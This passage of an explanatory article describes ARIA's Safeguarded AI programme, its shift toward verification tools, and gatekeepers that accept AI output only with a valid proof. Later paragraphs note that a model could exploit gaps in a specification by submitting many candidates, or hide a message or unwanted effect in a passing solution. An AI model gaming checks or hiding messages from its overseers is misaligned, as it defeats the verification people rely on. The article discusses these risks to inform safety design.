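The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put these ideas into practice with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

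Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a major part of it in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to train specialised ones. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications that would have controlled physical systems.

Ammann, who has since become director, reports in the updated programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that £18 million has moved from training models to building verification tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software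 and hardware. The thesis presents verified energy systems and medical devices as later ambitions.

### Proofs about outputs

The new projects attempt something narrower than verifying the language model. They require it to deliver a proof with each piece of work, which avoids the problems of the model's size and the missing definition of "harmless". Omohundro describes a gatekeeper that accepts a solution only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets a specification. The guarantee depends only on the specification and the small program that checks the proof, so it holds even if the model has a trillion parameters and any number of faults.

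Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the two programs to behave the same way for all permitted inputs, and the Rust program to be free of certain security flaws.

There is good evidence that verified software is worth having. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. AI may reduce that labour, including for proofs about a model's own code.

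The specification remains the weak point. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A model that submits thousands of candidates until one passes is likely to find such gaps, and the checker will accept any program that exploits them.

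A capable model might also hide a message or an unwanted effect in a solution that meets the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the model could only give the answer or withhold it. This could work for a problem with one numerical answer, but many different programs can sort a list correctly, so for code one could at most limit the model's freedom.

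Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making AI systems safe. Machine learning is most useful for tasks that nobody can write explicit software for, and people will keep using it for those. No proof checker can assess the medical advice, summaries or judgements about photographs that a language model gives.
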